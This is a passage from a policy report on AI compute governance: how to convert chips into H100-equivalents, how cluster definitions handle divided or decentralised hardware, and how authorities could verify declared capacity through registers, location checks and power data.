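A chip's weight still depends on its version. The B200 and B300 rows describe chips in ordinary eight-chip servers. The same generation also comes in racks of 72 linked chips, as the GB200 and GB300. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists an 8-bit rate of 5,000 for these versions, which raises their weight from 2.3 to 2.5.

### Where the rules agree and where they part

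The 16-bit, 8-bit and TPP rules give the same result for any chip whose dense rate, like the H100's, doubles each time the number's width is halved. The A100, the B200 and the MI300X all meet this condition, so a regulator dealing only with these chips could use any of the three rules.

For other chips, the gap between the 16-bit and 8-bit rules depends on how much a chip speeds up when it switches to 8-bit numbers:

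8-bit weight ÷ 16-bit weight = (8-bit rate ÷ 16-bit rate) ÷ 2

AMD (2024) lists 383 trillion operations per second for the MI250X with both 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the MI250X's 8-bit weight is half its 16-bit weight. Rubin's 8-bit rate is an unusually high 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, so its 8-bit weight is more than double its 16-bit weight. NVIDIA put most of this generation's improvement into narrow formats, making Rubin 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits and 3.9 times as fast at 8 or 4 bits.

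The A100's weight also depends on whether a rule counts integer arithmetic. The chip can multiply 8-bit integers but has no mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which developers use for training. If a rule counted only floating-point rates and fell back on the next wider format, the A100 would count at its 16-bit speed of 312, and its weight would be 0.16 instead of 0.32. Some evidence supports a figure in between. NVIDIA projected that H100s with 8-bit arithmetic would train the language model GPT-3 up to four times as fast as A100s, which implies a weight of 0.25. That projection also gave the H100s a faster network, so it overstates their advantage a little.

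A rule that counted only integer operations would do much worse. NVIDIA has almost eliminated 8-bit integer arithmetic from its latest chips, and Rubin performs only 250 trillion such operations per second, so it would count as an eighth of an H100. A workable 8-bit rule has to use the faster of a chip's integer and floating-point rates, as Epoch AI's does.

The B300 departs from the pattern at 4 bits. Its dense 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate, so its TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, even though the two chips are equally fast at 8 and 16 bits. Faster dense 4-bit arithmetic is the main difference in speed between the two chips. The headline rule, which uses the highest advertised rate, misses this difference because both chips have the same sparse 4-bit rate.

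The TPP rule can overstate a chip's capacity when the chip supports an unusual format. AMD says its MI350X is as fast with 6-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones, at 9,227 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 6 gives a TPP of about 55,400, compared with 36,900 at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The MI350X and the B200 have nearly identical speeds in those three formats, yet the rule counts the MI350X as 3.5 H100-equivalents and the B200 as 2.3. An MI350X buyer who never uses 6-bit numbers would still have to declare about 50% more capacity than someone who bought the same number of B200s.

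Because the TPP rule takes the highest product, it can't give a lower weight than the 16-bit or 8-bit rule, apart from rounding. This makes it the cautious choice for a regulator worried about missing capacity. The headline rule can understate capacity. For example, dividing the 800 trillion operations per second usually quoted for Huawei's 910C by the H100's sparse 8-bit rate gives the chip a fifth of an H100's capacity, while a like-for-like comparison gives it about four fifths.

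### A fleet of 10,000 chips

Suppose a company owns 2,000 A100s, 3,000 H100s, 3,000 B300s and 2,000 Rubin chips. A law requires the company to report if it holds more than 30,000 H100e but does not say how to convert its chips into that unit.

| Chips | 16-bit rule | 8-bit rule | TPP rule | Headline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 A100 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,300 |
| 3,000 H100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
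| 3,000 B300 | 6,800 | 6,800 | 10,200 | 13,600 |
| 2,000 Rubin | 8,100 | 17,700 | 17,700 | 25,300 |
| Total H100e | 18,500 | 28,100 | 31,500 | 43,200 |
| Above 30,000? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The highest total for the same 10,000 chips is 2.3 times the lowest. The A100s and H100s add almost nothing to this difference. The Rubin chips, a fifth of the chips, account for the whole gap between the 16-bit and 8-bit totals, and the B300s account for the gap between the 8-bit and TPP totals.

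The choice of rule also determines how many chips the company could buy before it had to report. It could add about 2,800 Rubin chips under the 16-bit rule, more than doubling the number it has, but only about 210 under the 8-bit rule. As companies replace older chips, more of their capacity will come from hardware for which the rules give different results, so a law that doesn't specify a conversion rule will become less precise each year.

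### Training at 8 and 4 bits

A reporting threshold for training should rate chips by the speed developers can get in the narrowest format that still trains good models. By the end of 2025, that format was 8-bit. In September 2025, NVIDIA's researchers described 8-bit training as widely adopted. In December, IFP called 8-bit the leading format for training but also wrote that most models still used 16-bit. Both could be true if the largest developers switched first.

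Four-bit training is newer and harder. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, the longest publicly documented 4-bit run at the time. At six operations per parameter for each token, the run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a quarter of DeepSeek-V3's total.

In NVIDIA's format, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To represent a wider range of values, the chip multiplies each block of 16 numbers by a shared scale factor, which is stored more precisely. If the largest number in a block is 600, the scale factor is 100, and a 470 in the same block becomes 4.7, which rounds to 4 and represents 400. A 20 becomes 0.2, which shows how a very large number can make small ones in its block round to zero.

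The researchers used several methods to limit the damage. Before some of the multiplications, they mixed each group of 16 numbers so that none was much larger than the others. They also rounded the gradients (the corrections a model receives during training) up or down at random. A gradient of 4.7 would become 6 about 35% of the time and 4 the rest, so the errors average out over many steps.

To measure the loss of quality, they trained the same model with 8-bit numbers, using a method based partly on work that DeepSeek published in 2024. Prediction error on held-out text was less than 1% higher for the 4-bit model through most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. Scores on standard tests were mostly close:

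| Test scores, % | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Mathematics, average | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual, average | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Programming, average | 59.5 | 56.7 |

The fall in programming scores may be partly noise, as the researchers suggest, since one of the two tests dropped at the last checkpoint. The rise in multilingual scores may also be partly noise. The experiment is good evidence that 4-bit training can work at this size, but it comes from a company that sells 4-bit hardware, and leading models are much larger.

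The experiment also wasn't entirely 4-bit. Training broke down when the researchers converted every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplying), so they kept 16% of them at 16 bits. They kept other parts, including the attention calculations that relate words to one another, in wider formats too. This greatly reduces the gain in speed. Assume for simplicity that every linear layer involves the same amount of work and that nothing else takes time. On a B300, the average speed would be

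1 ÷ (0.84 ÷ 13,500 + 0.16 ÷ 2,250) = 7,500 trillion operations per second

That is 1.7 times the chip's 8-bit rate, although its peak 4-bit rate is three times as high. The few layers kept in a wider format take more than half of the time. On a Rubin chip, the same mix would average about 15,600, which is slower than doing everything at 8 bits. Keeping the sensitive layers at 8 bits instead of 16, an option the researchers also recommend, would raise Rubin's average to about 30,200. A chip's 4-bit speed in training therefore depends heavily on its speed in wider formats, and neither the TPP rule nor the headline rule accounts for this.

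More recent evidence supports this. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens with NVIDIA's 4-bit method before training continued at 16 bits. Its developers did not exempt the first or last layers from the 4-bit method, so the need to keep some layers in a wider format may vary between models. Even so, training as a whole ran only about 20% faster than at 16 bits, whereas Blackwell chips perform 4-bit multiplications at four to six times their 16-bit rate. If the multiplications ran four times as fast, a 20% gain would mean they had taken just over a fifth of the original running time. A larger model might gain more, because it usually spends a greater share of its time on big multiplications.

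IFP reported in December 2025 that no flagship model was known to have used 4-bit training, and experts told it that companies were not yet getting extra training speed from Blackwell's 4-bit circuits. The TPUs and Trainium chips that Google and Anthropic relied on did not support 4-bit training. IFP's main estimate depended heavily on the choice of format. Assuming no exports or smuggling, it calculated that the United States would add 21 times as much computing capacity as China in 2026 counting Blackwell's 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much counting its 4-bit speed. IFP had earlier estimated a ratio of 31 using TPP.

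The dense 8-bit rate is the best supported of the four measures for a threshold on training. Using the 16-bit rate would halve Rubin's weight by assuming that its owner doesn't use the format the chip handles best. Counting 4-bit speed in full would credit the B300 with a threefold gain that nobody has shown in a complete training run. An owner who trains only at 16 bits would get less from its Rubin chips than the 8-bit rate implies, but it could switch to 8 bits without buying anything.

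An H200 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, but it can store a model's parameters at 4 bits and widen them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. In inference (running a trained model), this provides much of the benefit of 4-bit numbers, because memory bandwidth usually limits speed. IFP therefore thinks that comparing a Blackwell chip's 4-bit rate with an H200's 8-bit rate exaggerates Blackwell's lead in inference as well as in training.

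### What every peak rate leaves out

All four rules give the H200 the same weight as the H100, although NVIDIA lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, over 40% more than the H100's. According to IFP, NVIDIA reports that the H200 runs language models at up to twice the H100's speed. A single peak rate can't include such effects, which Epoch AI tries to include in its index for running agents.

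Links between chips can matter even more. NVIDIA has claimed that its GB200 runs a large model 30 times as fast as an H200, when the 8-bit rule implies a factor of 2.5. IFP broke this claim down:

- The GB200 used 4-bit numbers and the H200 used 8-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of 2.
- The GB200s had fast links among 72 chips and the H200s among only eight. Spreading the work over 64 poorly connected H200s reduced their utilisation by a factor of 3.5.

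Removing both leaves a factor of about 4.3 per chip. IFP notes that NVIDIA found the same factor when it compared a B200 with an H200 at 8 bits and without the large network. Adjusting for the H200's lower price reduces the factor to 1.7. The adjustment for the large network depends on whether owners can connect more than eight H200s with fast links. NVIDIA once advertised a system that did so but apparently no longer sells it. The 30-fold figure applies only when each user receives text quickly. In NVIDIA's tests, it fell to five when the system answered more slowly. A regulator could cite a credible source for almost any factor between 2 and 30.

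Software is difficult to separate from hardware in such tests. NVIDIA cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026 in which a B200 produced a million tokens for about $0.02 and an H100 for about $0.09. The B200 ran NVIDIA's own inference software, while the H100 ran a different program, vLLM. The B200 also delivered text somewhat more slowly to each user, which usually lowers the cost per token. The 4.5-fold saving therefore reflects differences in at least the chip, the software and the delivery speed.

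A chip's weight can also be too high if its software is poor. The Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e, but IFP reports that Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to repair, especially in large clusters. It says that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips after the Chinese government pressed it to use them. Ascends totaling 1,600 H100e may therefore be much less useful to a developer than 1,600 H100s. A software update could change that, though, and if the weight depended on software, the owner would then have to revise its declaration.

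Peak rates predict relative performance somewhat better for training. NVIDIA projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s. Rubin's dense rate is 3.5 times the GB200's at both 8 and 4 bits, but only about 1.6 times at 16 bits. The projection is therefore much closer to the result of the 8-bit rule than to that of the 16-bit rule, though it comes from the manufacturer and includes improvements in memory and links.

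### Ways to settle a conversion dispute

The simplest remedy is an official table that gives every chip model a fixed weight. A holder of 45 Ascend 910Bs could fall above or below a 16-H100e threshold, depending on which published speed they use. With the table, they would look up one number and know whether to report. Epoch AI's database of more than 180 AI chips shows roughly what such a table would involve. Most of its specifications come from data sheets, and many cells are empty because the information is unavailable or doesn't apply.

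A regulator would have to fill those cells and keep them stable while manufacturers revise their figures. A February 2026 copy of an NVIDIA page lists 144,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for eight Rubin chips, while the June data sheet lists 280,000 trillion. The 8-bit figure rose only from 136,000 trillion to 140,000 trillion. The June data sheet also lists 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per chip, but NVIDIA's product page lists 19.2. NVIDIA made similar corrections for older chips. An early data sheet for the card version of the H100 implied a dense 16-bit rate of 800 trillion operations per second, about 6% above the later figure.

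Small revisions to a chip's advertised speed can change how export rules treat it. AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* gives the MI325X a 16-bit rate of 1,307.4 teraflops, which yields a TPP of 20,918. This is 0.4% below the ceiling of 21,000 in the January 2026 export rule, so raising the advertised speed by half a percent could make the chip ineligible for case-by-case review. A conversion table should fix each chip's weight on a stated date and apply any correction only to later declarations.

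It also needs a provision for chips not yet listed. The TPP rule could apply until the regulator assigns a weight. Because that rule never gives a chip a lower weight than the 8-bit rule does, holders could not lower their H100-equivalent count by buying unlisted chips. The manufacturer of a chip that the TPP rule overrates, such as the MI350X, would have a reason to apply for a listing.

A permanent rule that counts each chip's highest rate in any format would avoid most arguments about which format to use, but it would make some holders declare capacity they can't use. If the regulator took the highest dense rate without weighting it by bit length, the B300 would count as 6.8 H100e and Rubin as 17.7, so a single Rubin chip would exceed the draft treaty's threshold.

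A measured benchmark would capture much of what peak rates omit. The regulator could specify a model and some training data, then measure how quickly each type of hardware processes them. This would show how much 4-bit arithmetic speeds up training in practice. Chip companies normally tune their systems to get the best score, but a holder of chips close to a reporting threshold would want a low one. An independent laboratory would therefore have to run the test with well-tuned software and repeat it as the software improved. The result would also depend on the number of chips and how they were linked, so it would describe a cluster more than a chip. A benchmark is therefore more useful for checking the weights in a table than for replacing them.

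Finally, the law could require a review of the 8-bit rule every year or two. The rule would need to be reviewed if leading developers began to train mainly at 4 bits, because it would then understate newer chips. But changing the format would be disruptive. If the rule compared a chip's dense 4-bit rate with the H100's 8-bit rate, the fleet of 10,000 chips would rise from 28,100 to about 60,000 H100e without its owner buying anything. The regulator couldn't correct this by doubling the threshold, because the change would double Rubin's weight, triple the B300's and leave the H100's the same.

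These remedies work better together. A law could define one H100e as 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, integer or floating-point, and publish the resulting chip weights in a table. It could apply the TPP rule to unlisted chips and schedule a review of the number format, based on benchmarks of complete training runs. Any new weights would need several months' notice, so that holders newly above the reporting threshold had time to report.

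## Hardware divided into groups below the line

With an official table of chip weights, a holder can look up how much each chip counts but may still not know which chips to add together. Suppose a company owns 60,000 H100s, half in one city and half in another. Counted at 8 bits, all the chips together exceed the 2023 order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but neither half does alone, so the company has to report them only if they count as one cluster.

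Companies spread hardware over several sites for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity in any one place. Compute structuring is dividing hardware or work so that each part stays below a threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe one form, in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers to stay under limits on training compute. They think new training methods have made this far more feasible but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

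### What a definition leaves open

A definition of a cluster has to specify which quantity to count, how chips must be linked to form one cluster, whose chips to add together, and over what period. The 2023 order, the 2024 proposed rule and the draft treaty all count operations per second, and a revision of the treaty also counts memory. They differ most in how chips must be linked, and they leave much of the rest unspecified.

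Neither the order nor the proposed rule requires a parent company to add its subsidiaries' chips to its own. But the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) defines a company broadly enough to include any organised group of people, so the Commerce Department could perhaps have treated a research consortium as one holder.

Customers who rent chips are a separate difficulty because someone else owns the hardware. Another clause of the order, in the Federal Register, told the department to propose reporting rules for American cloud providers whose foreign customers train certain large models. The rules would also have covered customers who bought access through foreign resellers. Until the department wrote its own test, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster in a single data centre, so a customer who split the training between two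 data centres would not have met the test.

The period a reporting requirement covers matters because hardware can change owners. The order covered possession of a cluster for as long as it lasted. The proposed rule covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which are one-time events. Read literally, the rule might omit a cluster that a company already owned when the rule took effect, although the department's introduction suggests it wanted those reported too. The treaty lets small groups of chips stay outside declared facilities only if nobody rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring.

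None of the three texts adds up capacity that someone holds at different times, such as chips rented in successive months. This omission is reasonable for a hardware threshold, since a threshold on training compute covers the total compute used over time.

### Three tests for a link

| | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same site | Required | Irrelevant | Sufficient |
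| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, sufficient |
| Indirect links | Count | Count | Not mentioned |
| Work on one task | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Sufficient |

The order's conditions must all hold, while any one of the treaty's is enough. That difference affects more cases than the choice between 25 and 300 gigabits per second:

| Case | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule | Draft treaty |
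|---|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model in two cities linked by very fast fibre | Two clusters | Probably one | One |
| Two unrelated firms keep unconnected machines in the same building | Two | Two | One |
| Volunteers train a model together over home internet connections | Separate machines | Separate machines | One |

The first row contains "probably" because the text of the proposed rule requires machines to be connected by "data center networking" of over 300 gigabits per second, and a company could have argued that a cable between two cities is not data centre networking. The department's introduction mentions only "networking".

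The treaty does not define co-location, so it is unclear whether two halls on one campus are in the same place. It also adds up the bandwidth between separate machines without specifying which links to count. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, if the sum covers a whole group of machines, about 420 homes together exceed 25 gigabits per second, although the drafters meant that figure to exclude home connections. The definition begins with "any set of AI chips", which on its own does not require the chips to be linked. The examples in the draft suggest a narrower meaning, but a government could insist on the literal one in a dispute.

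### Why link speed matters less than it did

In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the training data. They then combine their corrections to the model so the copies stay identical. Doing this after every small batch of data requires very fast links between the groups, which is why a regulator in 2023 could use a fast network to identify a training cluster.

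Newer methods let each group work alone for longer before the copies are combined. Kryś and colleagues report that this often cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500, which brings some training runs within reach of ordinary internet connections. A test based on link speed can therefore miss hardware that is training one model. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need. The total hardware that one organisation controls therefore remains informative even when link speed is not.

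They also distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates hardware at several distant sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and no central body coordinates the work. Their example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the start-up Prime Intellect, though they note that no project has yet managed without some central coordination.

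The difference between distributed training and a fully decentralised network matters when drafting a reporting rule, because in distributed training one organisation knows the total number of chips and can declare it. A fully decentralised network might have thousands of owners, each with a few chips and no idea how many the others have.

### The treaty's second limit

The treaty's November 2025 text limited only speed. A later revision adds a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the combined memory of 16 H100s. A group of chips that exceeds either limit is a covered cluster.

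Limiting the speed of each group does little to stop people from combining groups, because they can make up for the lower speed by using more groups. A limit on memory is harder to overcome this way. If every group holds a complete copy of the model, the model has to fit into a single group's memory, so limiting that memory limits the size of the model they can train together, however many groups take part.

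The H200, for example, has the same speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s equal 16 H100s in speed, so they do not exceed the first limit, but ten H200s have 1,410 gigabytes of memory and exceed the second. The revision therefore lowered the number of H200s at which a cluster is covered from 17 to 10. The effect is larger for slow chips with large memories, such as the H20.

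Some of the burden falls on people who don't train models. A small firm may have bought H200s because their memory makes them well suited to running a finished model, and the revision could bring its servers under the treaty. The limit is also less effective when participants split the model among themselves, so that nobody has to hold all of it. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis Research has trained models of about eight billion parameters this way. The treaty depends on its joint-work test to cover projects of that kind.

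### How much training could divided hardware support?

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper on MIRI's website, Rahman (2026) argues that developers could train at the scale of the leading models on dispersed hardware instead of in large data centres. Doing so would cost more. Epoch AI cites experiments in which splitting the work among eight groups was equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run split among 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations for the same result.

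Epoch AI agrees that decentralised training at that scale is probably feasible, but thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough hardware this decade. As of December 2025, the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models used. Decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year since 2020, and the largest runs overall about fivefold. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

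Past projects give some idea of whether such growth could last. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. A training network of that speed could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training took. The equipment that secures Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and a similar investment in AI chips would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. These two figures differ by a factor of more than 100, so they do little to narrow the forecast. Bitcoin's participants also earn money from their machines, and it is unclear who would pay the owners of AI chips as much.

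Rahman and Epoch AI disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rahman is concerned with developers who arrange their hardware to avoid regulation, and these might include rich companies that already have the chips. Epoch AI's forecast is about networks that have to recruit chips from other people. Both could be right. If so, distributed training by a developer with its own chips is a bigger problem for a law on large clusters than these networks are, and it also involves an organisation that can be made to report.

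The treaty's drafters can take little reassurance from the forecast, because their ceiling of 10^24 operations is far below the level of the leading models. By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had come within a factor of two of that ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that Templar, the largest active network it found, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 operations per second. That is about 300 times slower than a leading data centre but fast enough to reach the ceiling in 13 days.

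Researchers could settle the technical part of the dispute by training the same model twice with the same number of operations, once in a single data centre and once on dispersed hardware, and repeating the comparison with more groups and larger models. The existing evidence is indirect and doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the hardware. Epoch AI finds that INTELLECT-1 performs about as well as a conventionally trained model that used a similar number of operations. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised models do worse than others of similar size. These findings are compatible because the conventional model in Epoch AI's comparison is smaller, with 1.5 billion parameters.

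The rest depends on how many chips people would contribute. Epoch AI does not know what share of the world's AI chips is idle. Kryś and colleagues call for an estimate of how much computing capacity consumer cards and small clusters could provide together. A new count of decentralised runs would also help, because a year or two of slower growth would push the meeting point well into the 2030s.

### Adding up holdings under common control

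The simplest legal remedy is to make each organisation add up all the chips that it and its subsidiaries control, wherever they are. The AI Diffusion Rule did this for its annual allowance. For a reporting threshold, control should include rented chips, because only the tenant knows its total when it rents from several providers. Kryś and colleagues doubt that regulators could detect a run split among several clouds unless the providers shared information.

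Counting an organisation's total hardware would add almost no new reporters at a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s. Few corporate groups own close to that many, and those that do keep inventories. At 16 H100-equivalents, the rule would be a considerable burden. A university with five departments that each own four H100s has no large cluster, but it would have to find out what every department had bought and then file a report. An investment fund might have to ask every start-up in its portfolio. The law could reduce this burden by exempting very small sites from the total or by setting a higher threshold for an organisation's total than for a single cluster.

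If the authority also watches sales, it needs a similar rule for purchases, since one buyer can make many small purchases. One model is US banking law, which requires banks to identify customers who pay at least $3,000 in cash for cashier's checks or money orders, and counts "contemporaneous" purchases together. A rule for chips would have to replace "contemporaneous", which is vague, with a number of days or months. It would also require shops to keep records on customers who buy chips only for gaming.

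### A test of joint purpose

The treaty's joint-work test covers chips that their owners have networked "to perform workloads together", whatever the speed of the link. It therefore applies to separate owners who cooperate, whom a test based on common control cannot cover. It also keeps working when training methods change.

Its weakness is that an inspector cannot apply it by looking at the hardware and has to learn what the chips are doing, which may mean examining confidential work. The treaty's wording is also very broad. It does not require the joint work to be AI, so the volunteers of Folding@home, who contributed some 280,000 graphics processors at the peak, might have belonged to a covered cluster. Each of them knew about one or two machines and could not have calculated the total. Kryś and colleagues also mention a legitimate use of the same methods, which could let owners of private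 data, such as records from cars, train a shared model without handing the data to anyone.

A narrower test would cover only joint training of an AI model and would place the reporting duty on whoever organises it. Contributors would have to report only if they knew that the organiser had not. This would work for today's projects, which all have some central coordination, but not for a network with no organiser, where a law could do little except regulate the individual owners.

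### A lower line

Lowering the threshold requires no proof of control or purpose, but it is the least targeted remedy. Halving the threshold only doubles the number of groups someone would need for the same total capacity, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that the loss of efficiency grows slowly with the number of groups. Every honest holder between the old and new thresholds would also have to report, and under the treaty might have to move its chips. The authority would have to find many more small sites, in a size range where the treaty's drafters already expect serious difficulty.

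Banking law has a more targeted version. The Treasury Secretary can order businesses in a particular area to report transactions above an amount set in the order, if the Secretary finds this necessary to prevent evasion. An AI regulator with a similar power could lower its threshold for one region or type of chip where it had grounds to suspect evasion, without affecting other holders.

### An offence of deliberate splitting

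The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to split up transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports that banks must file, even if the money was earned legally. Attempting to do this or helping someone else do it is also a crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or acting as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. A similar law for AI hardware would punish an owner who split a cluster to avoid reporting it, even if the owner never trained a prohibited model.

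This remedy requires no extra paperwork, and the need to prove purpose protects a company that splits its hardware between two sites because neither has enough electricity for all of it. But purpose is hard to infer from the pattern alone. A shop whose takings are always slightly below the reporting amount makes the same deposits as someone avoiding a report, and a laboratory that can afford only a small cluster looks the same as one that deliberately stayed just below the line. Holders near the line might face investigations or file needless reports to be safe. The regulator could reduce this burden by giving binding answers in advance to anyone who describes their hardware and asks whether it counts.

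Enforcement would also be harder than in banking. A bank sees its customers' transactions and has its own duty to report them, whereas an owner of chips reports on itself. A cloud provider could report on rented hardware, but there may be no independent party to report on owned hardware after the sale.

The treaty already forbids governments from breaking up or reassigning chips in order to evade the duty to consolidate them or to take a group of chips out of the definition of a covered cluster. The second part of this rule could cause trouble for a university that sells half its machines because it can no longer afford to run them, since the sale may well take the rest below the line. The rule binds only governments, so each country would need its own law to apply it to private owners. That law should explicitly permit an owner to reduce its holdings through a genuine sale, and forbid it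 to keep using chips it claims to have given up.

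## Checking a declared capacity

Owners of AI chips write their own declarations, so the authority that receives a declaration needs other evidence to check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

Suppose a company declares 20,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). If the law gives each chip model a fixed weight, the authority only has to find out which chips the company has and how many to check this figure. Baker and colleagues borrow a distinction from nuclear inspections, which examine whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. Counting the chips in a known building is routine, but it is much harder to rule out a second building that the company never mentioned.

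### Sales and customs records

Sales records show how many chips a manufacturer sold and to whom, and customs records show where the exporter said they were going. Both already exist, but chips often change hands afterwards. NVIDIA typically sells to companies that build servers, which may sell them on through several distributors.

Journalists uncovered a case that Grunewald and Fist (2025) describe in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker who helped it set up a front company in Malaysia. The chips spent some weeks in a rented data centre there before going to China. An export record that correctly gave Malaysia as the first destination would still have been wrong about the real owner.

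Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used press reports and online listings to estimate factors such as the number of sellers and the chips each sells in a year. They found 132 listings for restricted hardware on three Chinese sites, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warn that some listings were probably fake. Their median for 2024 is about 11 times the median of 12,500 smuggled chips that they had forecast in 2023, assuming a concerted effort.

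Smuggled chips are hard to trace through records, because the buyers are hiding and American officials can do little once the chips reach China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. But an authority checking companies in its own country could demand documents from every firm in the supply chain. It could also use cloud providers' billing records, which list the chips each customer rents and for how long. Ansari considers billing records usable for monitoring now, but each provider's records omit chips that a customer runs itself or rents elsewhere.

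### A register of serial numbers

A register would record the owner and location of every chip by serial number, from the factory until someone certifies its destruction. Unlike sales records, it would follow a chip through each resale. The authority could get the figure it needs by converting the number of chips of each model directly into H100e. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register that also lists chip factories and data centres.

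Inspectors could check such a register by sampling. If a share *s* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If a company lists 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 100 of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Aarne and Petrie apply the same calculation to a different check, in which inspectors test one in every thousand devices for tampering as they leave the factory. The inspectors would then have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

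A sample drawn from the list can't reveal chips that aren't on it, so inspectors would also have to pick chips in the building and look up their serial numbers on the list. Neither check would find unlisted chips at another site.

The main gap in a new register would be the millions of chips already in use. Baker and colleagues expect these to be a challenge, though they think the authorities could trace many of them retroactively. Chips sold before the register began would also make up a shrinking share of the world's capacity, falling to about 15% after two years if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year. That might be tolerable for a rule about very large clusters, but unregistered older chips would remain a problem for much longer under the treaty's threshold of 16 H100e.

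A register needs no new technology, and Aarne and Petrie think the authorities could expand a basic version fairly quickly. Grunewald and Fist suggest a partial register for exported chips, in which BIS would use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or sells a restricted chip.

### Location checks built into chips

A register entry can be out of date or false, so it would help if the chip could provide evidence of its location. In one design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

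Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but they can't make it seem nearer. An honest owner may therefore fail the test if the nearest server is too distant, but a chip on another continent can't pass as long as its key remains secret. The method can tell many countries apart, but not two buildings in the same city.

Grunewald and Fist recommend a software version, in which BIS would require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents location checks as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to prevent physical tampering by well-resourced attackers and how to protect owners' privacy. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed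 compulsory location checks for export-controlled chips.

A set of signed replies would be good evidence that a company has at least that many chips in roughly the right place. It would not show that the company has no others, since older chips may lack the feature and an owner can leave chips disconnected. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss encrypted links that could confirm which chips are connected to one another. That would help determine which chips belong to one cluster, which is often impossible to tell from location alone.

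A capacity declaration does not require meters that would count every operation a chip performs. Ansari rates these meters as still needing research and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

A declared capacity can be checked against a site's electricity without relying on the chips or their owner's paperwork. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and 700,000 H100e, according to a summary by Epoch AI.

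Someone who knew only the power could estimate the capacity from Epoch AI's cluster data, in which 100,000 H100s need 143 megawatts. That is 1,430 watts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Dividing 1.1 billion watts by 1,430 gives 770,000 H100s, which is 10% more than Epoch AI's figure.

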